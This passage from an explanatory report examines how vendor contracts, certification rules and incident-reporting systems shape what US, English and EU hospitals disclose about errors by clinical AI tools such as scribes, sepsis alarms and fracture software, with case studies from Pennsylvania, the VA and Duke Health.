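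A contract between Los Angeles County's health department and Cerner shows how broad the wording could be. Its definition of confidential information began with source code and ended with "models, displays and manuals", MedCity News reported. A vendor has good reason to keep its source code secret, but a display is what a doctor sees on the screen. On a literal reading, the county could have breached its contract by showing another hospital a screen that cut off the end of a drug's name.

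These clauses can discourage disclosure even if the vendors are right that they rarely invoked them, because a cautious hospital asks its lawyers before it publishes anything. The corporate counsel of a large New England health system said that language like Cerner's discouraged reporting. David Classen, who co-wrote a 2011 Institute of Medicine report on the safety of health software, said insiders had told him that confidentiality and intellectual property clauses were "the biggest barriers to reporting adverse events". These people knew the contracts well, but nobody had counted the reports that the clauses prevented, and the eleven contracts that a reporter obtained are not a representative sample.

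### What the Cures Act changed

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary programme that certifies health record software. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified records, according to The Regulatory Review. The 21st Century Cures Act made free discussion of the software a condition of certification, and ONC put this "communications condition" into effect in 2020. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, a vendor may not restrict communication about six subjects:

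1. The usability of its software.
2. Its interoperability, meaning how well it exchanges information with other software.
3. Its security.
4. Users' relevant experiences with it.
5. The vendor's business practices in exchanging health information.
6. How a customer has used it.

Most software errors that affect patients fall under at least one of these categories. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) treats alerts, clinical decision support and error handling as parts of usability. It also protects information about ways the software "did not function as was represented by the developer".

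The strongest protection is for reports of adverse events, hazards and unsafe conditions to government agencies, accreditation organizations and patient safety organizations. A vendor may not restrict these reports even if they contain its trade secrets. The same applies to disclosures that the law requires.

When a hospital wants to tell anyone else, such as another hospital or a journal, the vendor may restrict some of what it discloses:

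- The vendor may keep confidential what users cannot see, including source code, software documentation and algorithms that run in the background.
- It may protect its intellectual property, but no more than necessary, and it may not prevent fair use of copyrighted material.
- It may restrict what a customer learned only by testing the product before its release.
- It may restrict what its own employees and contractors disclose.

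The vendor may require people to share only as many screenshots as they need to explain the problem, and to alter them only by resizing them or adding notes. In ONC's example, one screenshot is enough to show that the software cut off a medication's name, while a fault that involves several screens may need a screenshot of each. The vendor may limit videos to problems that a still image cannot show, such as a delay when a doctor enters an order.

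The permitted alterations do not explicitly include covering a patient's name, though HIPAA would often require it. A hospital could argue that a black bar counts as an annotation. It could also recreate the fault with an invented patient, which would leave no real name to cover and produce a clearer image.

#### How the condition works for an AI error

Suppose a certified electronic health record includes an AI sepsis alarm, and a hospital discovers that the alarm often misses patients transferred from elsewhere. The hospital may warn other customers and show them what appeared on the screen. If its engineers have also worked out from the vendor's technical documents that the model uses the wrong admission time, the vendor may forbid them to share that explanation with another hospital, because it concerns an algorithm that users do not see.

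The hospital may still give the full explanation to a PSO or a government agency. But the PSO generally has to keep it confidential, so it may not reach the engineers at other hospitals who could use it. They would have to rely on the description of which patients the alarm missed. That should prompt them to check their own alarms, but it won't always be enough to fix the problem.

#### Enforcement

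A vendor may not sign, renew or enforce a contract that violates the condition, and it risks losing its certification if it tries to enforce a forbidden clause. If a contract from before June 30, 2020 contains such a clause, the vendor must remove the clause when the parties next renew or modify the contract. Until then, the vendor must tell the customer every year that it will not enforce the clause.

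ONC also prohibits vendors from retaliating against or intimidating customers over protected communications. A vendor may still sue over statements it considers false or over the use of its intellectual property. Even a hospital that is confident of winning may decide that warning others isn't worth the legal fees.

### Screenshots before and after the rule

In a 2023 study, Bapna, Miller and Ratwani tested whether the condition had changed what people publish. They looked for screenshots in journal articles about EHR usability and safety. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) reports that 7.6% of the articles included screenshots before the rule and 7.5% after. The share that would have benefited from a screenshot nearly doubled.

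If gag clauses had been the main reason researchers left out screenshots, the share of articles with screenshots should have risen once vendors could no longer enforce the clauses. It did not, which suggests that removing a contractual restriction is not enough to change what people publish. But the study cannot show why researchers still left screenshots out. Some may not have known about the rule. The American Medical Association (AMA) seems to think this is common, since it presents its explanation of the rule as "debunking the myth" that vendors can silence users. Journal editors may have asked for the vendor's permission out of habit, and some of the later articles may describe work that began under older contracts. The researchers could learn more by asking authors directly.

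The study also covers only journals, so its figures would not change if hospitals started sending screenshots to each other or to PSOs. An article without a screenshot can still describe a fault. The results are therefore better evidence of how researchers illustrate faults than of how often hospitals disclose them.

### Which AI vendors the condition covers

ONC applies the condition only to developers of certified software, and only to their conduct regarding their certified products. A hospital's freedom to discuss an AI error therefore depends partly on how it bought the tool.

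| AI tool | Does the communications condition apply? |
|---|---|
| A sepsis alarm that is part of a certified health record | Yes |
| An uncertified product from a company that also sells certified records | No |
| A standalone scribe | No, unless the product is certified |
| Fracture software from a separate company | Not if it is uncertified, but the FDA's reporting rules still apply |
| A speech or language model that a scribe's vendor licenses from another company | Not to the model's supplier, unless it develops certified software |

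HIPAA would allow the hospital to publish a de-identified account of the man whose penicillin allergy the AI scribe left out, and to name the product. But if the scribe is a standalone product, its contract could forbid this, and the communications condition would not protect the hospital. The contract could even try to restrict reports to a PSO. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause, but few hospitals would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

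Even a restrictive contract may allow a useful warning, as Fox and colleagues' published failure rates show. But other hospitals would recognise the errors more easily if they could read the full notes.

A hospital may also struggle to tell which company's product caused an error, and until it does, it doesn't know which rules apply to discussing the fault. Doctors may open a scribe from inside a certified record, and the finished note may appear there too. If the scribe wrote down an allergy and the record failed to display it, the hospital may discuss the fault freely, but if the scribe left the allergy out, its vendor may be able to restrict that discussion.

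A model supplier's contract is usually with the scribe's vendor, so it does not directly bind the hospital. But it could prevent the vendor from telling the hospital which version of the model wrote the note, or that the supplier knew about a similar fault.

A contract for software that detects fractures cannot excuse a hospital from the reports that device law requires. But a gag clause could still discourage voluntary reports, such as one about a missed fracture that healed in a cast.

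### The end of federal model cards

The same certification programme requires vendors to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified software with such a tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, in what ONC calls a "model card". The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, shows that these facts include the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the data its developers used to train and test it.

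Suppose a nurse notices that the sepsis alarm keeps missing cases in pregnant women. If, according to the model card, the developers tested the alarm only on other adults, the hospital knows the alarm may not suit these patients. If the card reports that the alarm worked well in pregnancy, a recent update or a local installation problem becomes a more likely cause.

ONC has now decided to drop the requirement. Its page *HTI-5 Final Rule* confirms that the HTI-5 rule is final. The notice *Department of Health and Human Services*, from Congress's watchdog GAO, gives the publication date as October 28, 2026, and says that most of the rule takes effect on December 28. The rest takes effect on January 1, 2027.

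ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven. It did not soften its plan for model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the cards completely, along with vendors' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the information up to date.

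#### Was the requirement useful?

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose software, oversee it and investigate safety problems.

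The commenters have the better argument. A safety committee investigating a run of missed sepsis cases has time to read about training data, even if a doctor on a night shift does not. ONC's point about the FDA is also weak for predictive tools that are not devices. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much comes from dropping model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the rule's changes without mentioning the cards.

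Still, the change should not have a large direct effect on error reporting. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applied only to predictive tools that vendors supplied as part of certified software. A standalone scribe therefore never needed a card. The cards also described how developers had built and tested a tool, not what had gone wrong at other hospitals, so a vendor could have published an excellent card without disclosing that its latest update had broken the alarm.

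#### What happened to the communications condition

HTI-5 appears to leave the communications condition unchanged. The contents page of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists the five certification conditions it covers, and communications is not one of them. ONC's fact sheet on the proposed rule did not include it among the planned changes either.

However, losing the model cards could indirectly reduce what hospitals may share. A vendor has little basis for keeping a card secret when any user can open it in the software. If the vendor instead gives the same facts to the purchasing team in a technical document, it could argue that they are software documentation, which it may restrict. A hospital might then know that the sepsis alarm performed badly in pregnant women during testing, but be unable to quote the results to another hospital.

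### What a hospital can negotiate

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. In The Regulatory Review, Craige had suggested that regulators keep the cards and make them machine-readable, with a separate version for each release. A contract could also require machine-readable cards for each release, which would make it much easier to match an error to an update.

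Hospitals also need contract terms that deal directly with errors. A contract could hide an error or help a hospital learn from it.

| Subject | A term that could hide errors | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The software's output and performance are the vendor's confidential information | The hospital may describe faults to other hospitals, PSOs and regulators |
| Benchmarking | The hospital may not publish test results without the vendor's consent | The hospital may publish results after giving the vendor time to comment |
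| Logs | Only the vendor may see what the software produced and which version ran | The hospital may obtain these records for any case it is reviewing |
| Notice of faults | The vendor has no duty to mention errors at other hospitals | The vendor must warn all its customers about a serious fault by a fixed deadline |
| Data retention | The vendor deletes recordings and drafts on a fixed schedule | The vendor stops deletion when the hospital reports a problem |

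A benchmarking ban would matter most for scribes, because hospitals can compare them by running the same scripted visits through each. If a hospital found that one product omits allergies twice as often as another, it could still buy the better one, but the ban would stop it from telling other hospitals the reason for its choice.

Access to logs may do more for safety than freedom to talk about faults, because a gag clause affects only errors the hospital already knows about. Without logs, a hospital may never learn that the software caused an error.

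A large hospital group may be able to negotiate all these terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Hospitals could gain bargaining power by agreeing on a set of clauses and all asking for them. They could start by copying the wording of the communications condition into contracts for products it doesn't cover. Vendors of certified records already have to accept those terms, so a scribe's vendor would find it hard to argue that they are unworkable.

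#### A customer that kept quiet anyway

Better contracts would not guarantee that customers share what they know. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, is testing AI that screens requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. CMS did not announce this, and the public learned of it because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

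These tools decide on payment rather than guide care, and nothing in this account suggests that a gag clause kept CMS quiet. But CMS is a powerful customer that knew in detail how its vendors had failed, and it still did not publicise the failures. A hospital that worries about its reputation could easily stay quiet too, even if it were free to speak.

The records also show how much a customer can disclose without identifying any patients. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI did not. Some of the AI's decisions not to approve may not have been errors, since a tool can reasonably leave doubtful cases to a person. But a hospital could publish similar figures on how often its staff override an AI tool, and other customers could compare them with their own.

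### Who pays for the error

An indemnification clause requires one party to cover the other's legal losses. Suppose the man with the penicillin allergy sues both the hospital and the scribe's vendor, and a jury awards him $300,000 and holds them equally responsible. Normally each would pay $150,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from clinical use of the scribe's notes, the hospital pays the full $300,000, and probably the vendor's legal fees as well.

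The vendor might defend this clause by pointing out that a doctor must check every note before signing it, and that the vendor cannot make the doctor read carefully. This defense is reasonable for an obvious mistake but less convincing for a missing allergy, because omissions are hard to spot and the vendor is better placed than the doctor to reduce them.

The clause weakens the hospital's reasons to investigate the error, although it doesn't forbid the hospital to tell anyone about it. The hospital pays the same amount whoever was at fault, whereas without the clause it would save money if it could prove that the software was partly at fault. It might prefer not to discover that the scribe regularly drops allergies, since it would have to pay for any further claims. The vendor also has less financial reason to fix the problem, although it could still lose customers.

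A clause can instead require the vendor to cover losses that its software causes. The hospital then has a strong reason to preserve the recording and report the error promptly, but the vendor has more reason to dispute that its software was at fault and may insist on a confidential settlement.

#### The AMA's proposal

In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief on liability for patient harm caused by clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy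 it.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability to others, but its argument fits the case of the missing allergy well. The doctor should have read the note, but probably did not choose the scribe, decide when the vendor updated it or set the number of patients in the clinic that day. However, the brief does not change the law or any existing contract.

If lawmakers or hospitals limited indemnification by customers, hospitals would have more reason to find out when software was at fault. But vendors would then lose more money each time a customer documented an error, and have a stronger reason to demand gag clauses. The communications condition would largely prevent such clauses for certified records. Standalone scribes and other uncertified tools would need a similar rule, or hospitals might learn more about the errors but be less free to share what they found.

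## Hospital incident reports in Pennsylvania and at Duke Health

Since 2004, Pennsylvania has required its hospitals to report both harm and near misses to a confidential state database without identifying the patient, and a vendor's contract cannot excuse them from that duty. These rules address several of the problems that keep hospitals quiet about errors, yet state officials found very few AI errors when they looked in the database. This suggests that confidentiality is not the main reason hospitals hear so little about them.

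### What Pennsylvania hospitals must report

Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002), health workers who reasonably believe that a patient safety event has occurred must report it inside the hospital within 24 hours, unless they know that someone else already has. The hospital must then report it to the state.

The Act distinguishes events mainly by their outcome. A serious event kills a patient or causes an unexpected injury that needs extra care. An incident, such as a near miss, could have injured the patient but did not. Neither definition mentions devices, so a hospital has to report an AI scribe's error under the same rules as an error by fracture software. The Act does not cover doctors' private offices, where some scribe errors presumably happen.

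The table applies these rules to the case of the man whose penicillin allergy the scribe left out, and adds a third kind of event, infrastructure failure.

| Type of event | Example | Who receives the hospital's report | Possible fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event | The man takes amoxicillin and needs treatment for the reaction | The Patient Safety Authority and the Department of Health | $1,000 a day |
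| Incident | A pharmacist notices the missing allergy before the man takes the drug | The Patient Safety Authority | None |
| Infrastructure failure | A computer outage cuts staff off from patients' records | The Department of Health | $1,000 a day |

The Patient Safety Authority is a state agency that studies reports but does not regulate hospitals. The Department of Health regulates them and receives reports of serious events for that purpose (Patient Safety Authority, 2026). Other hospitals cannot read the individual reports, but they learn from the Authority's articles, training and recommendations. The Act requires the Authority to post its statewide recommendations online.

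#### How the Act protects reporters

Reports to the Authority may not contain a patient's name or any other information that identifies an individual, but they can still include useful detail. In one sample report in the Patient Safety Authority's *Reporting Requirements*, a doctor changed a patient's diet order without removing an old comment that contradicted it. Kitchen staff held the meal tray until someone could clarify the order, and the patient received no tray for four days and developed a kidney injury. Another hospital could look for the same fault in its own ordering software without knowing who the patient was.

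The Act also protects people who give information to the Authority, the department or a hospital's safety committee from criminal and civil liability for doing so, unless they knew or had reason to believe the information was false and acted out of malice. Employers may not retaliate against staff who report. Lawyers cannot obtain the reports from the Authority for a civil case, but they can obtain the original medical records.

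These protections leave some reasons for fear. State officials may use serious event reports to act against a hospital's licence or discipline a health worker. The hospital must also tell the patient about a serious event in writing within seven days, which could prompt a lawsuit even though the letter is not an admission of liability. (The Act does not require the letter to mention software.)

Pennsylvania's courts have also limited the protection for a hospital's own documents. On September 12, 2023, the Superior Court ruled that an administrator's interview notes for a root cause analysis were not protected (Gajer and MacDonald, 2023, *Eroding Privileges*). The same day, it held that the MCARE Act does not let a hospital withhold the identity of someone who filed an anonymous internal report (Bordas & Bordas, *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Concludes the MCARE Act Does Not Preclude Hospital's...*).

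Reporting an incident carries much less personal risk. The report goes only to the Authority, the hospital doesn't have to write to the patient, and an uninjured patient has little reason to sue. If fear were the main obstacle to reporting, we would expect AI errors to appear at least among the incidents.

#### How many reports arrive

Pennsylvania's facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025, and 96% of them were incidents (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). Hospitals filed nearly all of the reports, an average of about four a day for each of the state's 215 hospitals. The state's reporting system, which also collects reports of infections in nursing homes, holds more than 5.8 million reports in total.

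A hospital can connect its own incident system to the state's and send incident reports directly, though it cannot send reports of serious events this way. Once a nurse has entered an AI near miss in a connected system, reporting it to the state takes little extra work.

### The search for AI events

In an October newsletter article on events involving AI, the Patient Safety Authority (2025) described its search as preliminary and said its findings came from a limited sample of reports. It did not give the size of the sample, the number of reports that involved AI or the method of finding them. The search probably relied on keywords, because the Authority warned that staff may miss AI's involvement if a report doesn't mention "AI" or name the product.

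The reports came from small and large hospitals and from many departments. Most involved one of four uses of AI:

- Watching for patients who were about to get out of bed.
- Interpreting data from patient monitors.
- Reading images such as X-rays and CT scans.
- Dictating notes.

In most of the reports, the AI had detected a problem or was being used to prevent one. Many described an important finding on an image that a person missed and the AI then caught. In others, the AI correctly predicted that a patient at risk of falling was about to get up, but staff could not reach the bed in time.

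Only a few reports described AI as a cause. In some, the AI misread an image. In another, a new AI program for a monitoring device overwhelmed staff with notifications, which reportedly delayed their discovery of an urgent finding. Each notification may have been accurate, so a hospital that checked only the software's accuracy could have missed the danger.

Rebecca Jones, who directs the Authority's data science and research, described the same pattern in a later interview with the Betsy Lehman Center, *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. She said the Authority had not received many reports involving AI, and that these more often described AI helping to identify an event early than causing it. In several reports, a radiologist had missed a fracture that the AI found.

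### Why so few reports blame AI

Studies of the tools suggest that AI errors are not rare. At UC Davis, about one AI-drafted note in 20 contained a potentially serious error. Doctors would correct many such errors before signing, but an error that could have injured a patient and didn't is close to the Act's definition of an incident. Even modest use of AI scribes in Pennsylvania's hospitals should have produced more than a handful of reports.

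AI may rarely cause serious harm because doctors and pharmacists catch most of the dangerous errors, but the Authority's search is not enough to establish whether this is true.

Clinicians may also not think of an AI error as something to report. Jones asked whether it counts as an event when a clinician disregards an AI recommendation because it is clinically inappropriate, or when the recommendation was not ideal but not exactly wrong. She suggested that many clinicians see these situations as an expected part of working with AI. A doctor who adds a missing allergy to an AI scribe's draft note probably thinks of this as editing. If 20 doctors do the same in a week, the scribe has a serious problem, but the hospital receives no reports of it.

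#### Errors that nobody recognises

The Authority's own explanations are mostly that staff don't recognize AI's role in an event. Staff may not know that a product contains AI, or that its design contributed to the event. They may follow a poor recommendation and discover the mistake only much later. Even if they suspect the software, they may not understand it well enough to include the important facts in a report.

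This would also explain why the reports so often describe AI catching human errors. When AI finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, people learn of the mistake from its alert, so the report mentions the AI. When both miss the fracture, there is no alert to mention, and the report describes a missed fracture. Reports will therefore tend to credit AI for its successes and blame people for errors that both made. AI may prevent more harm than it causes, but the Authority's findings are not good evidence of that.

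The same newsletter includes a story, unrelated to AI, about how easily people overlook a missing alert. One Sunday night, a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She sent a test page to her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it because nobody else had noticed. A doctor has no equally quick way to check whether fracture software has stopped finding wrist fractures.

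#### A form that does not ask

The Authority asks hospitals to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and the name of the software in the description of an event, presumably because its form has no field for AI. Without such a field, the database could contain hundreds of AI errors that a search cannot find because the reports describe them as ordinary missed fractures or medication errors.

Jones hopes large language models will help, because they can search for an idea instead of a particular word. A model might recognise "the computer didn't flag anything" as a possible AI error, but it could not find the software's role in a report whose author never mentioned it.

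#### Where confidentiality still matters

Privacy law is a poor explanation for the low count. State law requires the reports, the reports leave out the patient's identity, and none of the reasons the Authority gives for missed AI events concerns privacy.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out, but hospital staff in Pennsylvania file hundreds of thousands of reports a year about falls, medication errors and other events under the same rules. Fear could explain the lack of AI reports only if staff were more afraid to report errors involving AI than other errors. They might be, since the public holds hospitals more responsible for harm that involves AI. A cautious clinician could also report the missed fracture and deliberately leave out the software, but only after realising that the software was involved.

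The Authority could test these explanations using reports of missed fractures from hospitals that use fracture software. It could ask the hospitals to check whether the software had analyzed each image and what it had shown. If the software had missed many of the same fractures, the database already contains AI errors labeled as something else. The Authority could then ask the people who filed those reports whether they knew the software had missed the fractures.

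### The Veterans Affairs search

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, allows staff to use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. VA's inspector general was reviewing the chatbots when it published a memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, on January 15, 2026. The memorandum warned that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the chatbots for clinical use had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

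The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Investigators searched the department's incident reporting system for any mention of AI and found none. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year.

Staff were using the chatbots. Nearly 11,000 people were active on an internal discussion site about VA GPT over 90 days. On an app where staff shared their prompts (the instructions they give a chatbot), 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation in which the AI left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information. The researchers considered 17% of these omissions major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

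A count of zero more plausibly reflects a failure to report problems than safe software. Confidentiality is an unlikely cause, because these reports were within the government's own system and did not have to go to a vendor, a court or another hospital. VA OIG does not list the words its investigators searched for, so they may have missed reports that said "Copilot" instead of "AI". But even a few such reports would be a very small number for a system this large.

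The reporting form was part of the problem because staff choose the cause of an event from a list that did not include AI. In 2025 the National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list, but the agency had not made a formal decision. The centre's AI lead told investigators that a safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient and never identify the chatbot's role. The AI lead called the problem "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

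VA also has no way to find the records that staff wrote with a chatbot. If it learned that Copilot had been leaving allergies out of summaries, it could not tell which patients' records to check.

VA had classed the ambient scribe it was testing as "high-impact" AI, which requires testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not apply the same safeguards to the chatbots, although staff were using them for much the same work. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. VA OIG reasonably rejected the comparison because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, writes new text that a doctor can paste into a patient's record.

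After the memorandum, the centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise AI-related events. The health service aimed to finish this work by April 2027. Comparing reports from before and after the change would show how much difference the form makes, especially if VA introduces the new category before it trains staff.

### How much harm hospitals record at all

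Hospitals miss much harm that has nothing to do with AI, so an AI category can solve only part of the problem. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals in the HHS inspector general's study missed 49% of harm events, and that investigators could not tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16%. Hospitals had definitely recorded about 35%, or 94 of the 266 events for which they returned surveys.

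The 35% includes events that staff did not report voluntarily. Hospitals most often found the recorded events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). The published summaries do not give the number of events found only through staff reports, but their share of all harm must be well below 35%.

Voluntary reports may still catch only about one harm event in seven, a rough estimate based on an older federal study. In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. That study examined incident reporting systems, and staff had filed no incident report for the vast majority of the events, according to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) on the federal safety site AHRQ PSNet. The newer study also counted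 other surveillance systems, so the fall from 86% to 49% does not necessarily mean that staff now report more.

Both figures predate the general use of ambient scribes and chatbots, since even the newer study covered patients from 2018.

Recording an event also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Among the 48 recorded events that investigators had enough information to follow up, hospitals had looked for the causes of 17 and made safety improvements after 11. Their reason for not investigating was often that they considered the harm unpreventable or a known risk of treatment. They could easily treat a missed fracture the same way, since doctors missed fractures long before they had software to help.

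Record review finds harm that nobody reported, which makes it a promising way to look for AI errors. But the reviewer needs to see which software contributed to the patient's care.

### Duke Health's AI flag

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, is trying to make the software's role visible in the incident reports that its staff already file. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom runs Duke's AI governance programme, describe the process:

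1. Duke gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for it. Users should learn about its known risks, and how to report problems, before they start to use it.
2. A person who files an ordinary incident report can flag that AI was involved. This is typically someone who uses the tool or a member of the patient relations staff.
3. The flag brings a clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the AI governance team into the normal safety review. They work with the tool's two owners to find the root cause.
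4. The clinician records what happened, how severe it was, what caused it and how much harm it could have done, even if someone prevented the harm. The owners then make the necessary changes.
5. Reviewers refer severe events to the leaders of AI governance.

Suppose the man with the penicillin allergy had his reaction at Duke. The doctor who treats him files a report and flags it because she knows the clinic uses a scribe. The reviewers ask the model owner for the transcript, find the allergy there and conclude that the software left it out when drafting the note. The clinical owner could then have doctors confirm allergies separately until the vendor fixes the fault. Without the flag, the reviewers might simply have advised the first doctor to read notes more carefully.

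#### Smaller concerns and dashboards

Duke keeps a separate log for AI concerns that are not safety events, such as tools that are hard to use, seem unfair to some patients or fit badly into the working day. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff can send these concerns to an inbox that the AI governance team reads. For example, doctors might complain that the scribe puts allergies at the bottom of a long note. These complaints are not safety events, but together they could help explain one. Staff can also use the log to report corrections that they would never enter in an incident system.

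Dashboards show Duke's leaders and safety committees how many issues, safety events and severe events each tool has had, and where they occurred. Duke normalises the counts, presumably by how much staff use each tool. The public reports about the TruDi surgical system lacked that information.

A rising count could also be good news. Jones points out that reports increase more often because people are recognising and reporting more events than because more events are happening. Duke should expect more reports after it introduces the flag, and its leaders should not treat the increase as a reason to withdraw a tool.

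#### Does it work?

Duke has not published results. Joyce and colleagues do not say how many reports staff have flagged or what Duke has changed in response. In March 2026 Nicoleta Economou, who directs the programme, said that Duke was still "introducing" the flag, so it may be too early for results.

The best available evidence is the opinion of Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, which also lets staff indicate in an incident report that AI may have been involved. He called this "a weak solution" that would not catch much, because staff who encounter a problem may blame something other than the AI. He still thinks hospitals need some immediate way to report AI problems.

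He is probably right on both points. A flag helps when someone already suspects the software, so it is useful for a scribe whose draft the doctor can read. It does little for the woman with the broken wrist, because her junior doctor saw no alert and had no reason to suspect anything.

Hospitals could reduce this weakness by not relying only on the reporter. Joyce and colleagues say that some health systems have an AI specialist review every incident report that might involve a clinical AI tool. Hospitals could also add the flag automatically. If the incident system could check which tools had processed a patient's images or notes, it could attach the software's name and output to a report of a missed fracture. The hospital would need access to the logs, which a vendor may control. Economou also said that many settings have no consistent way to link an event to a specific AI system.

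Duke could also measure what the flag misses by having its AI reviewers check a random sample of unflagged reports each month for AI tools that contributed to the incident. If they found AI errors in 2% of 500 unflagged reports, a count of flags would have left out ten reports.

MedStar plans to test its AI tools repeatedly, much as an evaluation tool from Leapfrog, a hospital safety group, tests clinical decision support. A hospital could run the same invented consultations through its AI scribe after every update and count the allergies missing from the notes, without waiting for a clinician to notice an error.

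### Medicare's credit for an AI field

Medicare now gives clinicians a small financial incentive to copy part of Duke's approach. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) raises or lowers clinicians' payments according to a score, part of which they earn by completing approved improvement activities. CMS's *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet* lists a new activity for 2026 called "Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" (IA_PSPA_34). Completing it in 2026 affects payments in 2028.

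To earn the credit, a practice must add a field for AI-attributable events to its safety reporting system and have one protocol for identifying harm linked to AI and another for preventing it from happening again. *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, a page from MDinteractive, which helps practices submit their data, gives the full requirements. Under the activity's description, the field would cover near misses as well as harm, but the evidence requirements say only that the two protocols should "ideally" include them. That is a pity, because near misses are probably the most common AI events and the least risky to report.

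The definition of AI includes any electronic tool that supports clinical decision-making, automated or not, so a practice does not have to work out whether the FDA considers the software a device. A scribe that only drafts notes may not qualify, but a practice could sensibly include it anyway, since other doctors will base decisions on those notes.

The activity's effect will depend on how many practices choose it over other ways to earn the same kind of credit. Improvement activities make up 15% of the final score for large practices and 50% for small ones, according to the College of American Pathologists. Small practices so have a stronger incentive to take part, but they may have less AI expertise to investigate what their staff report. Clinicians in a large hospital group may have access to more expertise, but they can't change the group's incident form themselves.

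Under the requirements, a practice doesn't have to send its AI reports to Medicare, the vendor or anyone else. Clinicians only have to attest that they carried out the activity for at least 90 continuous days and keep the documents in case of an audit. A practice that added the field and wrote the two protocols could earn the credit even if it received no reports.

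## Reporting in England and the European Union

Pennsylvania's hospitals and the VA reported very few AI errors, but both work under American law. If HIPAA, American lawsuits or the 2005 Act were the main cause of the low numbers, hospitals abroad should report more. England and the European Union (EU) make a useful comparison because their privacy laws explicitly allow for safety work. In England, state-backed schemes also pay most negligence claims over National Health Service (NHS) care, so doctors who report errors rarely risk their own money. However, the public in England and the EU sees much less of what hospitals and companies report about devices than the American public does.

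### How English hospitals report AI errors

If the man with the penicillin allergy had seen his doctor at an English hospital, staff would have recorded his reaction in the hospital's own incident system, which sends reports to the national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). NHS England runs LFPSE to find risks that a single hospital might not see. LFPSE accepts reports of near misses as well as harm, from any kind of care, so staff can report an incident without knowing whether the scribe is a medical device.

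Staff can also report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme began by collecting reports of medicines' side effects and now also takes reports about software and AI. The MHRA defines adverse incidents to include any event that injured someone, almost did so, or affected a person's diagnosis or treatment. A hospital could report the woman's missed wrist fracture even if it healed in a cast. Clinicians and patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers have legal duties. The government strengthened those duties in Great Britain from June 16, 2025, according to the MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025).

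In the summer of 2025, the MHRA urged GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools. It had searched the Yellow Card database and found no incident reports about AI scribes, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The survey of British scribe users showed that GPs were nonetheless seeing errors.

One GP who commented on the article offered an explanation. He didn't use a scribe but assumed that doctors treat its notes as a first draft. He would not report himself for a slip in his own first draft, and asked, "Why would AI be different?" One answer is that a fault in a scribe can affect every practice that uses it, while his slip affects only one note. But his view closely matches Jones's suggestion that clinicians in Pennsylvania see correcting AI as part of the job.

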